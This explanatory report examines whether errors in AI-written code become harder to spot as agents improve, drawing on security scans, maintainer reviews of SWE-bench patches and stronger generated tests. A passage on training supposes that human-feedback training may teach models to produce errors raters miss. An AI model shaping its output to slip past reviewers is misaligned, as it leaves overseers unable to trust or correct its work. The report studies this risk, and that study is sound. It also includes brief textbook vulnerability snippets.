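# Whether the errors left in AI-written code and documents become harder to spot as AI agents improve

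## What is claimed about the errors that remain

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step human direction. Related systems draft spreadsheets, clinical notes and court filings. As these systems have improved, they have made fewer obvious mistakes, such as code that does not run. Many users say that the remaining mistakes look right and get past the people checking. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) made an early version of this claim, reporting that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate "its mistakes become more subtle". Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, extended the claim to documents and research in *On Working with Wizards*, a September 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, where he wrote that the better the AI gets, the harder it is to know whether it is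 wrong. Evidence on the claim comes from security scans, patches that pass their tests, experiments on reviewers and on training, production failures, clinical notes, court filings and exam-style comparisons of models with people.

### How people check AI-written work

When someone gives an agent a coding task, it produces a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code. A patch submitted for review before merging is called a pull request. Automated tests then run the changed program on inputs with known answers. If the tests pass, a person or a second AI model reads the diff, which lists the lines the patch adds and removes. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes into the project, merges the patch or sends it back. A document goes through a similar process, usually without tests. Someone reads the draft, compares it with the sources if there is time, and signs it or returns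 it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When they review agent code, 56% inspect diffs, 38% rely on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but many developers seem to be the main reviewers of the code they ask agents to write. Reading diffs can't catch every problem, because agents also run commands and open files, and the effects may never show in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

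Public records suggest that human review of agent code has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked pull requests on GitHub and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They warn that some of their trends reverse under equally defensible choices of analysis, such as whether to count the developer who launched the agent as an independent reviewer.

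In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis points out that a programmer working alone on unfamiliar code must understand it or fail, so the task itself tests their understanding. Even a willing reviewer of an AI patch that has already passed its tests has no such check, and can approve the patch while wrongly believing they understand it.

### Obvious and subtle errors

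A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false acceptance rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. An obvious error is one that an ordinary review usually catches, and a subtle error is one that it usually misses, regardless of how much damage the error does.

OpenAI published an example of a subtle error in a function meant to open a file only if the file is inside a folder called /safedir. The sample solution works out the file's full path and checks that the path starts with "/safedir". The code runs and refuses most outside files, but it also accepts anything in a folder called "/safedir_old", because that name starts with the same characters. Someone who reads the line for its general sense will miss the error, but someone who has seen this flaw before will spot it immediately.

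How hard an error is to spot depends on the reviewer. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment in which Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people and 11 checking tools. Only 15% of the people found a number stored as text, while the tools scored 82%. On a formula that left out a variable, the people scored 58% and the tools 18%.

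An error is also harder to spot when the reviewer has less time to look for it. Aurigemma and Panko note that formal code inspections cover only about 100 statements per session because detection rates drop in longer ones. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays one practitioner's report that a week's changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At 100 statements per session, inspecting that much code would take a hundred or more sessions a week.

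AI reviewers also miss errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), 57 of 110 defective items were never flagged in twenty AI readings, though the paper cautions that "never flagged here does not mean never flaggable". Raters traced most of the 57 to points that the specification had left open, but one rater agreed with its own earlier verdict on only 7 of 11 repeated items. If that diagnosis is right, such errors are hard to find because the reviewer has nothing to check the answer against, not because the work is polished. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people are unreliable at finding deep logical bugs, so agents should take over the job. That would change which errors count as subtle, but the idea of a subtle error would still be useful.

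### Four claims

Writers on the subject tend to combine several claims in one sentence. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) tells engineering managers that AI pull requests have 1.7 times more issues and that polish makes the bugs harder to spot. PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review*, from a security-training company, predicts that easy flaws will become rarer while subtle logic flaws remain and "may even multiply". There are at least four claims here, and any of them could be true without the others.

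One claim is that obvious errors disappear faster than subtle ones, so subtle errors make up a growing share of those that remain. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, gave a well-known version in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said that agents' errors were no longer simple syntax errors but "subtle conceptual errors". This is weak evidence, because he could describe only the errors he had noticed. He had also gone within weeks from writing about 80% of his code by hand to giving agents about 80% of it, so the tasks had probably changed along with the models. A proper test would give an older and a newer model the same tasks, find the errors by a more reliable method than ordinary review, and then measure what share of them ordinary reviewers miss. A higher share for the newer model would support the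 claim, and an equal or lower share would count against it.

The count claim, that subtle errors become more numerous per piece of work, is stronger. Only a rise in their number on comparable tasks would support it. If subtle errors fall from 40 to 30 per thousand changes while obvious ones nearly vanish, the mix claim is true and the count claim is false. LeadDev's figure of 1.7 cannot settle the question, because it covers issues of every kind and does not compare older models with newer ones. There is a plausible mechanism for a rise, though. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers look less deeply at code that reads as clean and idiomatic, a quality they call "surface plausibility". They drew the idea from some 3,100 blog posts and forum threads and present it as a theory for others to test. If they are right, polish could make a formerly obvious error subtle without changing the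 underlying mistake.

The attention claim is that reviewers catch the same error less often when errors are rarer among the items they review, that is, when the prevalence of errors is lower. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" of 1983, the observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The paper's argument covers fatigue, lost skill and volume of work as well as rarity, and these occur together in a real workplace, since better agents also produce more code. Isolating the effect of rarity requires an experiment in which comparable reviewers look for identical errors, placed among many other errors in one condition and few in the other. Equal catch rates would refute the claim.

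One claim is that training itself may favour errors that people do not notice. Developers train many chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Raters may reject visible mistakes but approve hidden ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve fluent output and developers then treat those approvals as signs of success. The claim would be supported if, on questions with known answers, people accepted a larger share of a model's wrong answers after such training than before it. If that share stayed level or fell, the claim would fail for that model and task. A shift in the mix towards subtle errors would not be enough to establish the claim, because training that only removed visible mistakes would produce the same shift.

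### An invented example

Suppose an early model and a later one each produce 1,000 changes. Each wrong change contains exactly one error, and reviewers never reject a correct change. For both models, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. All the figures here are invented. The escape rate is the share of all changes, right and wrong, that still contain an error after review.

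| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 200 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 30 |
| All errors (prevalence) | 240 (24%) | 50 (5%) |
| Subtle share of errors | 17% | 60% |
| Obvious errors caught | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Subtle errors caught | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
| All errors caught (catch rate) | 192 (80%) | 27 (54%) |
| Errors that escape (escape rate) | 48 (4.8%) | 23 (2.3%) |
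| Changes read per error caught | about 5 | about 37 |

The number of escaped errors halves, but the catch rate drops by a third because most of the improvement in the work came in errors that reviewers were already catching. Reviewers are no worse than before, though it may feel like a decline to them because they read seven times as much for each catch, and 21 of the 23 errors that surface later are subtle.

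For any number of error types, write f₁, f₂ and so on for how often each type occurs, and c₁, c₂ and so on for the catch rate on each. Then:

average catch rate = (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …) ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

number of escapes = f₁(1 − c₁) + f₂(1 − c₂) + …

The average catch rate falls when a larger share of errors belongs to types with low catch rates, even if the catch rate for each type stays the same. The number of errors that escape depends on how many errors of each type occur. A falling average catch rate is therefore compatible with better, worse or equally good work, and telling which requires those numbers.

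The formulas also show how large each claimed effect would have to be to cancel the later model's gain. Under the count claim, subtle errors would have to rise from 40 to about 66 per thousand changes for 48 errors to escape, as with the early model. Under the attention claim, only 50 errors would escape even if reviewers grew so bored that they approved everything, barely more than with the early model. Higher volume could cancel the gain more easily, because a team that merges a little over twice as many changes at the later model's rates lets through as many errors in total as it did with the early one. Escape counts also give trivial and ruinous bugs equal weight.

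### Errors found and errors missed

In practice, a team's records show only the errors that review found, 192 at first and 27 later. The later model may make 50 errors, of which 23 escape, or it may still make 240, of which 213 escape because inattentive reviewers catch only 11%. *Facing the Facts* (2008), on errors in spreadsheets, calls the catch rate defect removal efficiency and stresses that its denominator, the number of defects in the product, is never known and has to be estimated.

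One way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss is to plant some. If reviewers find eight of ten planted errors, they have perhaps found 80% of the real ones too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output to see whether overseers are still paying attention. However, people tend to plant simple faults, and Aurigemma and Panko report that planting has worked for estimating the easier errors left in software but failed for the hard ones. They also found that people detect natural spreadsheet errors about as well as planted ones, which supports the method. Planting errors therefore seems a sound way to check reviewers' attention, but not a reliable way to estimate how many subtle errors remain.

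Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, uses the overlap between independent reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors remain. The more their findings overlap, the fewer errors probably remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate. The method can also underestimate the remaining errors when some are subtle. Suppose two reviewers with the catch rates in the invented example above independently read the later model's changes. Each finds 27 errors on average and they share about 19, so the simplest form of the method gives a total of 27 × 27 ÷ 19, or about 39. Together they have found about 35, which leaves an estimated 4 undiscovered, but the true number is 15. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap large.

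*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates how likely a user is to meet a defect that testing missed, rather than how many defects remain. The estimate is the number of defects that testers reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. If 10 defects appear only once in 500 reports, the estimate is 2%. On average, the method overstates the risk. It needs reports of real encounters, and a user who does not notice a wrong number will not report it. For errors of that sort, the practical course is to put accepted work through a stronger check than the review it passed, such as further tests, a specialist's reading or a period in production. The number of errors found this way is a minimum for the number the review missed.

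## Security flaws in 28 AI-built applications

After review, code can go through stronger checks, such as a security scan. In July 2026 the security company Theori published scans of 28 applications that AI agents had written or rewritten. Its report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, is credited to Xint, the name of Theori's scanner, and covers five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3.

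Twenty-seven of the applications were small. Claude models built some from a careful specification for a URL shortener. Models from both companies built the others from a casual request for a simple board (a web forum) that didn't mention security. The 28th was Gnuboard7, a large content management system that AI had rewritten from an older forum package. *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) instead describes it as an application that people built and that Theori then asked AI to harden.

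The scanner produced 8,827 detections. Merging duplicates left 513 findings, and Theori kept 434 after checking each one against the source code. Xint claims to have proved that attackers could exploit all 434, but in its caveats it describes the same findings as "not exploit-proven" and says that nobody ran live attacks. The caveats also give a rejection rate of about 4% for both groups, while the published counts imply 25% for the small builds and 6% for the rewrite. The 434 are probably real flaws, but Theori has not shown that attackers could exploit all of them.

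Theori sells the scanner, so it gains when AI code looks dangerous. Any type of flaw that the scanner detects poorly would also look rare in the results. Theori ends the report by claiming that AI code is becoming "less discernible to human readers", but it did not ask any reviewers to read the code. The test can show which flaws AI agents leave behind, but not how many of them a person would have caught.

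### Flaw types and where they show

An injection flaw lets text from a visitor run as a command. Suppose a site looks up users in its database with this line:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a name changes the meaning of the command, and the database returns every user. The usual defence is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. In cross-site scripting, another kind of injection, an attacker hides a script in, for example, a forum comment, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who reads the comment.

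An exposed secret is a password or key written in the code. Many web applications use a secret key to sign the cookie that keeps a user logged in. If the code contains `SECRET_KEY = "dev"`, anyone who guesses the key can forge a cookie and log in as someone else.

Resource exhaustion means a few requests can use up a server's memory or computing time. A page that loads every post in a forum works well with 20 posts but may stall the server with two million. The fix is a limit, such as 50 posts per page or ten requests per minute.

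An access-control flaw lets a user see or change something that they have no right to. These two lines show a customer an order:

```
order = get_order(order_id)
return show(order)
```

A customer who opens order 1001 can change the number in the web address to 1002 and read a stranger's order. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. No single line of the code is wrong, and the same code would be fine for a public catalogue, or if another part of the program had already checked that the order belonged to the customer. To see that a check is missing, a reviewer has to know who may view orders and whether any other code enforces that rule.

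*ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding access-control flaws, attributes the difference to how the two types are defined. In every program in a given language, injection means that untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without first being made safe, so a scanner can check for it with one general rule. Access rules depend on what each application is for, so no general rule covers them. In a test on 30 access-control flaws, CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners that work from general rules, found none.

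Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. An injection flaw is visible in one line of code and fixed in one line, but setting a sensible limit on requests requires knowing how many the service should expect, and the code often doesn't include that number.

The division isn't perfect. A reviewer who thinks to check for a page limit may notice from a single function that it's missing, and an injection flaw can span several files if the visitor's text arrives in one and reaches the database in another. Ordinary reviewers would still probably catch more injection flaws than missing ownership checks, though Theori did not test this.

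### The small builds and the large rewrite

Theori's researchers expected to find injection and simple access-control flaws throughout the applications. The counts from their charts follow. Each percentage is a share of that column's findings.

| Type of flaw | 27 small builds | Large rewrite | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) | 93 (21%) |
| Authorization, including IDOR | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) | 88 (20%) |
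| Access to forbidden files or internal addresses | 10 (5%) | 44 (18%) | 54 (12%) |
| Injection of all kinds | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) | 44 (10%) |
| Weak credentials and exposed secrets | 18 (9%) | 0 | 18 (4%) |
| Other | 72 (37%) | 65 (27%) | 137 (32%) |
| Total | 196 | 238 | 434 |

Xint's statement that injection "barely showed up" is true of the small builds, where the models usually wrote prepared statements without being asked, but injection made up 17% of the findings in the rewrite. Theori had no scan of the older software for comparison, so the rewrite may have introduced these flaws or carried them over.

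The 21% for resource exhaustion combines 36% in the small builds with 9% in the rewrite. Xint warns that many of these flaws do harm only under certain conditions, such as after an attacker has filled the site with data, and it treats the number rated high-severity as an upper bound on the real impact.

Access-control flaws, by contrast, rose from 11% of findings in the small builds to 28% in the rewrite. The small builds usually had the simple check that stops one user from editing another's post, but in larger applications, someone who managed one board could also edit boards they didn't manage. Xint hypothesizes that when a program has to enforce a rule in hundreds of places, a few of them will lack the check. That is plausible, but the groups differ in more than size, since the small builds started from nothing and the rewrite started from a mature product. A single large system also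 can't establish a trend. Xint publishes no line counts, so the 66 flaws in the rewrite could even be fewer per line of code than the 22 in the small builds.

A second security company, Tenzai, found a similar pattern in new applications. According to SecurityWeek, Tenzai had five coding agents each build the same three applications, and the 15 resulting applications contained 69 flaws. None had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The agents did worse on access control when the rules were complicated, and all five wrote a feature that let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice. Tenzai's team added in an abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026) that the agents often failed to clean visitors' input, but the frameworks they used stopped injected scripts from running. At least some of the improvement on injection therefore comes from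 modern libraries that are safe by default.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed web applications whose makers had largely left the coding to AI. More than 90% had at least one security flaw. The applications had 339 access-control flaws and 199 injection flaws in total, so injection flaws have not disappeared from AI-written software, although older models may have written some of this code.

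These results fit the mix claim for small new applications but do not establish it, because all five models in Theori's study are recent. Theori compared their results with what its researchers had expected to find, not with an older model's work.

### Secrets and debug settings

Theori's most severe findings don't fit the mix claim well. The scanner rated 23 flaws in the small builds as critical, and 11 of them were exposed secrets or weak password storage. Six more involved unsafe dependencies or debug mode, a developer setting that can let anyone who triggers an error run code on the server. Only two were authorization flaws. Reviewers who know to look for a hard-coded key or a line such as `debug=True` can spot it immediately.

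Xint suggests that models pick up these defaults from quick-start examples in their training data. The defaults do not affect whether the application runs, so someone who only tries it out won't notice them, even if they are obvious in the code. Many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not report reading diffs, so even flaws this obvious could often get through.

Older tools made the same mistakes. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and found 995 flaws in the 567 answers. Between 73% and 90% of each tool's answers had at least one flaw. Debug mode accounted for about a quarter of the flaws. Some answers included a comment warning that the code was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application".

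One task asked for a function that pings a web address to check whether a server responds. IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines that passed the visitor's text straight to the operating system, a textbook injection flaw. When the researchers added a request to validate and sanitize the input, it wrote 36 lines with the necessary checks. Injection of all kinds made up only 77 of the 995 flaws, or 8%, even though 18 of the 81 tasks came from a set designed to provoke it. Injection's share was low well before Theori's test, which makes its near-absence in the small builds look less striking.

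Morkonda and colleagues rated 98% of the flaws as high or critical. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because they assigned severity by category and 11 of the 12 categories they searched for are rated high or critical. The tasks also described isolated functions without the surrounding application, so the study provides little evidence about access rules in large systems. GPT-4o was the detector for six of the categories, so it checked its own code as well as the other tools' code.

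Debug mode, hard-coded credentials and poorly protected passwords together made up more than half of the flaws in that study, while the closest equivalents made up about 12% in Theori's small builds. This is the best sign in either study that obvious flaws have become a smaller share, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and scanners differed, and Morkonda and colleagues did not look for resource exhaustion, the largest group of flaws in Theori's small builds.

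### Flaws per piece of work

The security company Apiiro claims that both the mix and the number of flaws have changed. For *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), it ran its own analysis engine on tens of thousands of code repositories and the work of several thousand developers at very large companies. It reports that syntax errors in AI-written code fell by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%, while architectural design flaws rose by 153% and privilege escalation paths, which let users gain permissions they should not have, rose by 322%. Apiiro sells software that finds and fixes such problems, and advertises it on the same page.

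Taken at face value, these figures match the mix claim almost exactly. But Apiiro gives percentages without counts. If logic bugs fell from 1,000 to 400 while privilege escalation paths rose from 10 to 42, the mix would have shifted even though the total fell by more than half. Apiiro also doesn't say whether the baseline was earlier AI code or code that people wrote. The fall in logic bugs seems to conflict with PentesterLab's prediction that subtle logic flaws would remain and might multiply, unless Apiiro uses "logic bugs" to mean simpler mistakes.

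Apiiro's strongest evidence for the claim about the number of flaws is a tenfold rise in security findings from AI-generated code between December 2024 and June 2025, to more than 10,000 a month. A team that uses AI for more of its code will get more findings from AI code even if the code is no worse, so the rise doesn't show that the rate of flaws changed. Some of the growth was also in easy-to-see flaws. Developers using AI exposed keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud service nearly twice as often as other developers.

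The page is more useful on how AI-assisted work reaches reviewers. Apiiro reports that developers using AI made three to four times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, but grouped them into fewer and much larger pull requests. One pull request changed an authorization header, the part of a web request that shows who sent it, across several services but missed one. A reviewer could have found nothing wrong with any line in that pull request, because the error was in a service it did not change.

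There is limited evidence on whether AI code has more flaws than code that people write. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) scanned 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared. They checked the scanners' reports by hand and confirmed 56 flaws, 31 in ChatGPT's code and 25 in code that users had pasted in. They conclude that AI code is "about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developer-written code".

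These counts don't support that conclusion, because likelihood depends on how much of the code came from users and how much from ChatGPT. The two rates would be similar if users had supplied half the snippets, but users' code would have been about seven times as likely to contain a flaw if they had supplied a tenth. People also tend to paste in code that is already giving them trouble. Belozerov and colleagues summarise a study with a better baseline. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared Java code from ChatGPT with answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, and found 248 flaws in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the answers. Both studies looked at early versions of ChatGPT, so neither can show whether flaws have become more or less common since.

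*Broken by Default* (2026), which tested seven models on the same 500 prompts, comes closest to a comparison over time. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced vulnerable code for 62.4% of the prompts, and its successor GPT-4.1 for 54.0%. Two later models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so for 49.2% and 48.4%, though neither is its maker's strongest model. Critical findings fell proportionally less, from 166 for GPT-4o to 155 for Haiku and 146 for Gemini.

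On identical tasks, the newer models wrote vulnerable code less often, which is evidence against a general worsening. But the count claim concerns subtle errors, which could have increased while the overall rate fell. Integer arithmetic had the highest failure rate of any category, at 87%. Code with this kind of flaw can look correct and fail only when a number grows too large for the space the program set aside for it. If most reviewers miss such flaws, and newer models produce them more often, the count claim could still be right.

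## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A test covers only the inputs its author chose, just as a security scanner finds only the kinds of flaw it was built to find. A plausible-but-wrong patch passes the tests used to judge it but fails stronger ones.

Most of the evidence on such patches comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented in 2024. It is a set of 500 problems, screened by people for fairness, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real issue (a bug report or change request) that the project later settled by merging a fix. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, a model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. The issue counts as solved if the project's tests that failed before the official fix now pass and those that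 passed before still do. The second condition guards against patches that break something else. The developers wrote these tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, so the tests may accept some wrong patches and reject some right ones.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

The research organisation METR tested whether maintainers would accept AI patches that had passed the tests. Its report, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covers 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the patches. Four active maintainers reviewed them, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers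 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. METR concedes that the blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognise the style of AI code. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, but without the projects' automated checks. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to overlook missing tests.

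The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The merge rate is on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below it without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Using the adjusted average, a little over 40% of passing patches would not be merged, which METR describes as "roughly half".

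The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at either end, about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

A more common objection is that maintainers disagree about style. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul said that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". METR partly answered this by also asking maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When METR counted any patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so taste in the finishing touches can't explain most of the gap. However, the adjusted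 gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the patches for each of Sphinx and pytest, so we can't tell whether those gaps reflect strict reviewers or weak patches.

The comparison with human patches is also unfair to the agents, which had one attempt, while the human patches had usually been through review before their projects merged them. METR expects that feedback and better prompting would fix many of the problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. In an earlier METR experiment, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a set of larger tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge.

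### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant it damaged something unrelated, and "code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. If the mix claim holds here, functional failures should have declined faster than quality complaints from one model generation to the next.

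METR's account of the models does not show a steady shift from core failures to quality problems. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among them. With Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and drew only quality complaints. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly by drawing fewer quality complaints, which does not fit such a shift. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer whom LeadDev interviewed, said that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had largely moved past core failures, which does fit. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

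Functional failures may have risen partly because the maintainers received more patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing patches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51.

Even a clear trend in these reasons would not settle whether the mix of errors is changing, because METR recorded only the errors that maintainers caught. A complaint about code quality also doesn't imply a subtle error, since clumsy code can be correct.

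### Stronger tests built from the official fix

Better tests can catch errors that both the original tests and a reader would miss. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write such tests, using the official fix as the model of correct behaviour. GPT-5 first reads the issue, the fix and the original tests, and writes tests for unusual cases. It then loosens any that require incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which lines of code depend on the lines the fix changed, and GPT-5 adds tests for any dependent lines that no test has run yet.

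In the next stage, GPT-5 looks for gaps in the original tests by writing altered versions of the official fix that are subtly wrong but still pass them. One problem concerned a data format in which "NO" marks a missing value in any mix of upper and lower case. The altered version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the original tests didn't include. A majority vote of three AI judgments determines whether an altered version behaves differently from the official fix. If it does and still passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the official fix passes and the altered version fails. If it behaves the same but a test rejects it, GPT-5 loosens that test.

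Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests, and the failures were spread across 251 of the 500 problems. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes and 14 surface errors (mismatched types, mishandled boundaries and off-by-one errors). Every patch in the sample had already passed a round of tests that would have removed most surface errors, so the sample can't support their conclusion that models have "largely solved surface-level code correctness".

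### An empty tuple in Sphinx

One rejected patch came from Sonar's agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Sphinx turns Python expressions back into text so that it can print them in documentation. Python stores the index in `A[1, 2]` as a tuple, an ordered list of values, and a tuple usually prints with its own parentheses. The patch removes them when a tuple appears as an index. In simplified form, it does this:

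```
if isinstance(index, ast.Tuple):
    inside = ", ".join(show(item) for item in index.elts)
    return name + "[" + inside + "]"
```

For `A[1, 2]`, the code joins "1" and "2" into "1, 2" and returns `A[1, 2]`, which is correct. It fails on `A[()]`, whose index is an empty tuple. With no items to join, `inside` is empty, and the code returns `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The official fix removes the parentheses only if the tuple has at least one item.

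The original tests used only non-empty tuples. The new test adds `A[()]` and checks the exact text returned. This input is unusual but plausible, since an empty tuple is written `Tuple[()]` in Python's type hints. A reviewer who tried the patch's logic on an ordinary index would find nothing wrong.

Other rejected patches got the main request wrong. One issue was a request for Django, a framework for building websites, to show a "Save as new" button to users who could add records, instead of those who could change them. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet required both permissions, so a user who could only add and view records never saw the button. The original tests did not include such a user.

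### Failures that the tests caught and missed

Yu and colleagues also scored models that all ran in the same minimal agent software, which makes it easier to compare older and newer models on the same tasks. The first two columns of figures in the table below are percentages of the 500 problems. A "missed failure" is a patch that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The last two columns are calculated from Yu and colleagues' scores.

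| Model | Failures the original tests caught | Missed failures | Missed share of all failures | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 76.8 | 6.4 | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | 35.0 | 16.4 | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort (November 2025) | 34.0 | 18.4 | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort (December 2025) | 28.2 | 15.0 | 35% | 21% |
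| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 46.4 | 12.8 | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 25.8 | 17.4 | 40% | 23% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 35.2 | 19.0 | 35% | 29% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025) | 29.4 | 16.2 | 36% | 23% |
| Claude 4 Opus (May 2025) | 32.4 | 17.0 | 34% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (November 2025) | 25.6 | 16.4 | 39% | 22% |

If the original tests stand in for an ordinary reviewer, these figures support the claim that the errors that remain as models improve are more often hard to spot. The tests caught nearly all of GPT-4o's failures but missed between a third and two-fifths of the newest models' failures. The share they missed rose a lot between weak and strong models but only a little between recent ones, and it hardly changed for Claude Sonnet.

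The evidence is weaker for the claim that the number of these errors rises as models improve. Wrong patches that passed the tests more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, partly because a model has to write a patch that nearly works before it can fail in this way. Among the strongest models, the number stayed between 15 and 19 per 100 problems, and it fell slightly from each Claude model to its successor. In most of these comparisons, a passing patch also became somewhat more likely to be correct, though GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

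But automated tests and human reviewers miss different errors. A direct measurement would require running the stronger tests on patches that maintainers had approved, which neither METR nor Yu and colleagues did.

### What the issue asked for

All of these figures depend on the stronger tests being fair. GPT-5 builds the tests from the official fix, so a test may require something that the fix happens to do but the issue didn't call for. In one pytest problem, the official fix cut a displayed value to 42 characters, and a generated test required every patch to stay within that limit. Yu and colleagues checked the tests for all 500 problems by hand, found 53 problems with requirements of this kind, and corrected the tests before calculating the 19.78%. Excluding those 53 problems gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

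Some of the remaining demands are debatable. Another Django issue asked the framework to pass a database password to an outside program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The new test supplies the password as the number 123456, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. The official fix converts it, so Yu and colleagues call the patches wrong. A maintainer could reasonably reply that the password setting should have been text.

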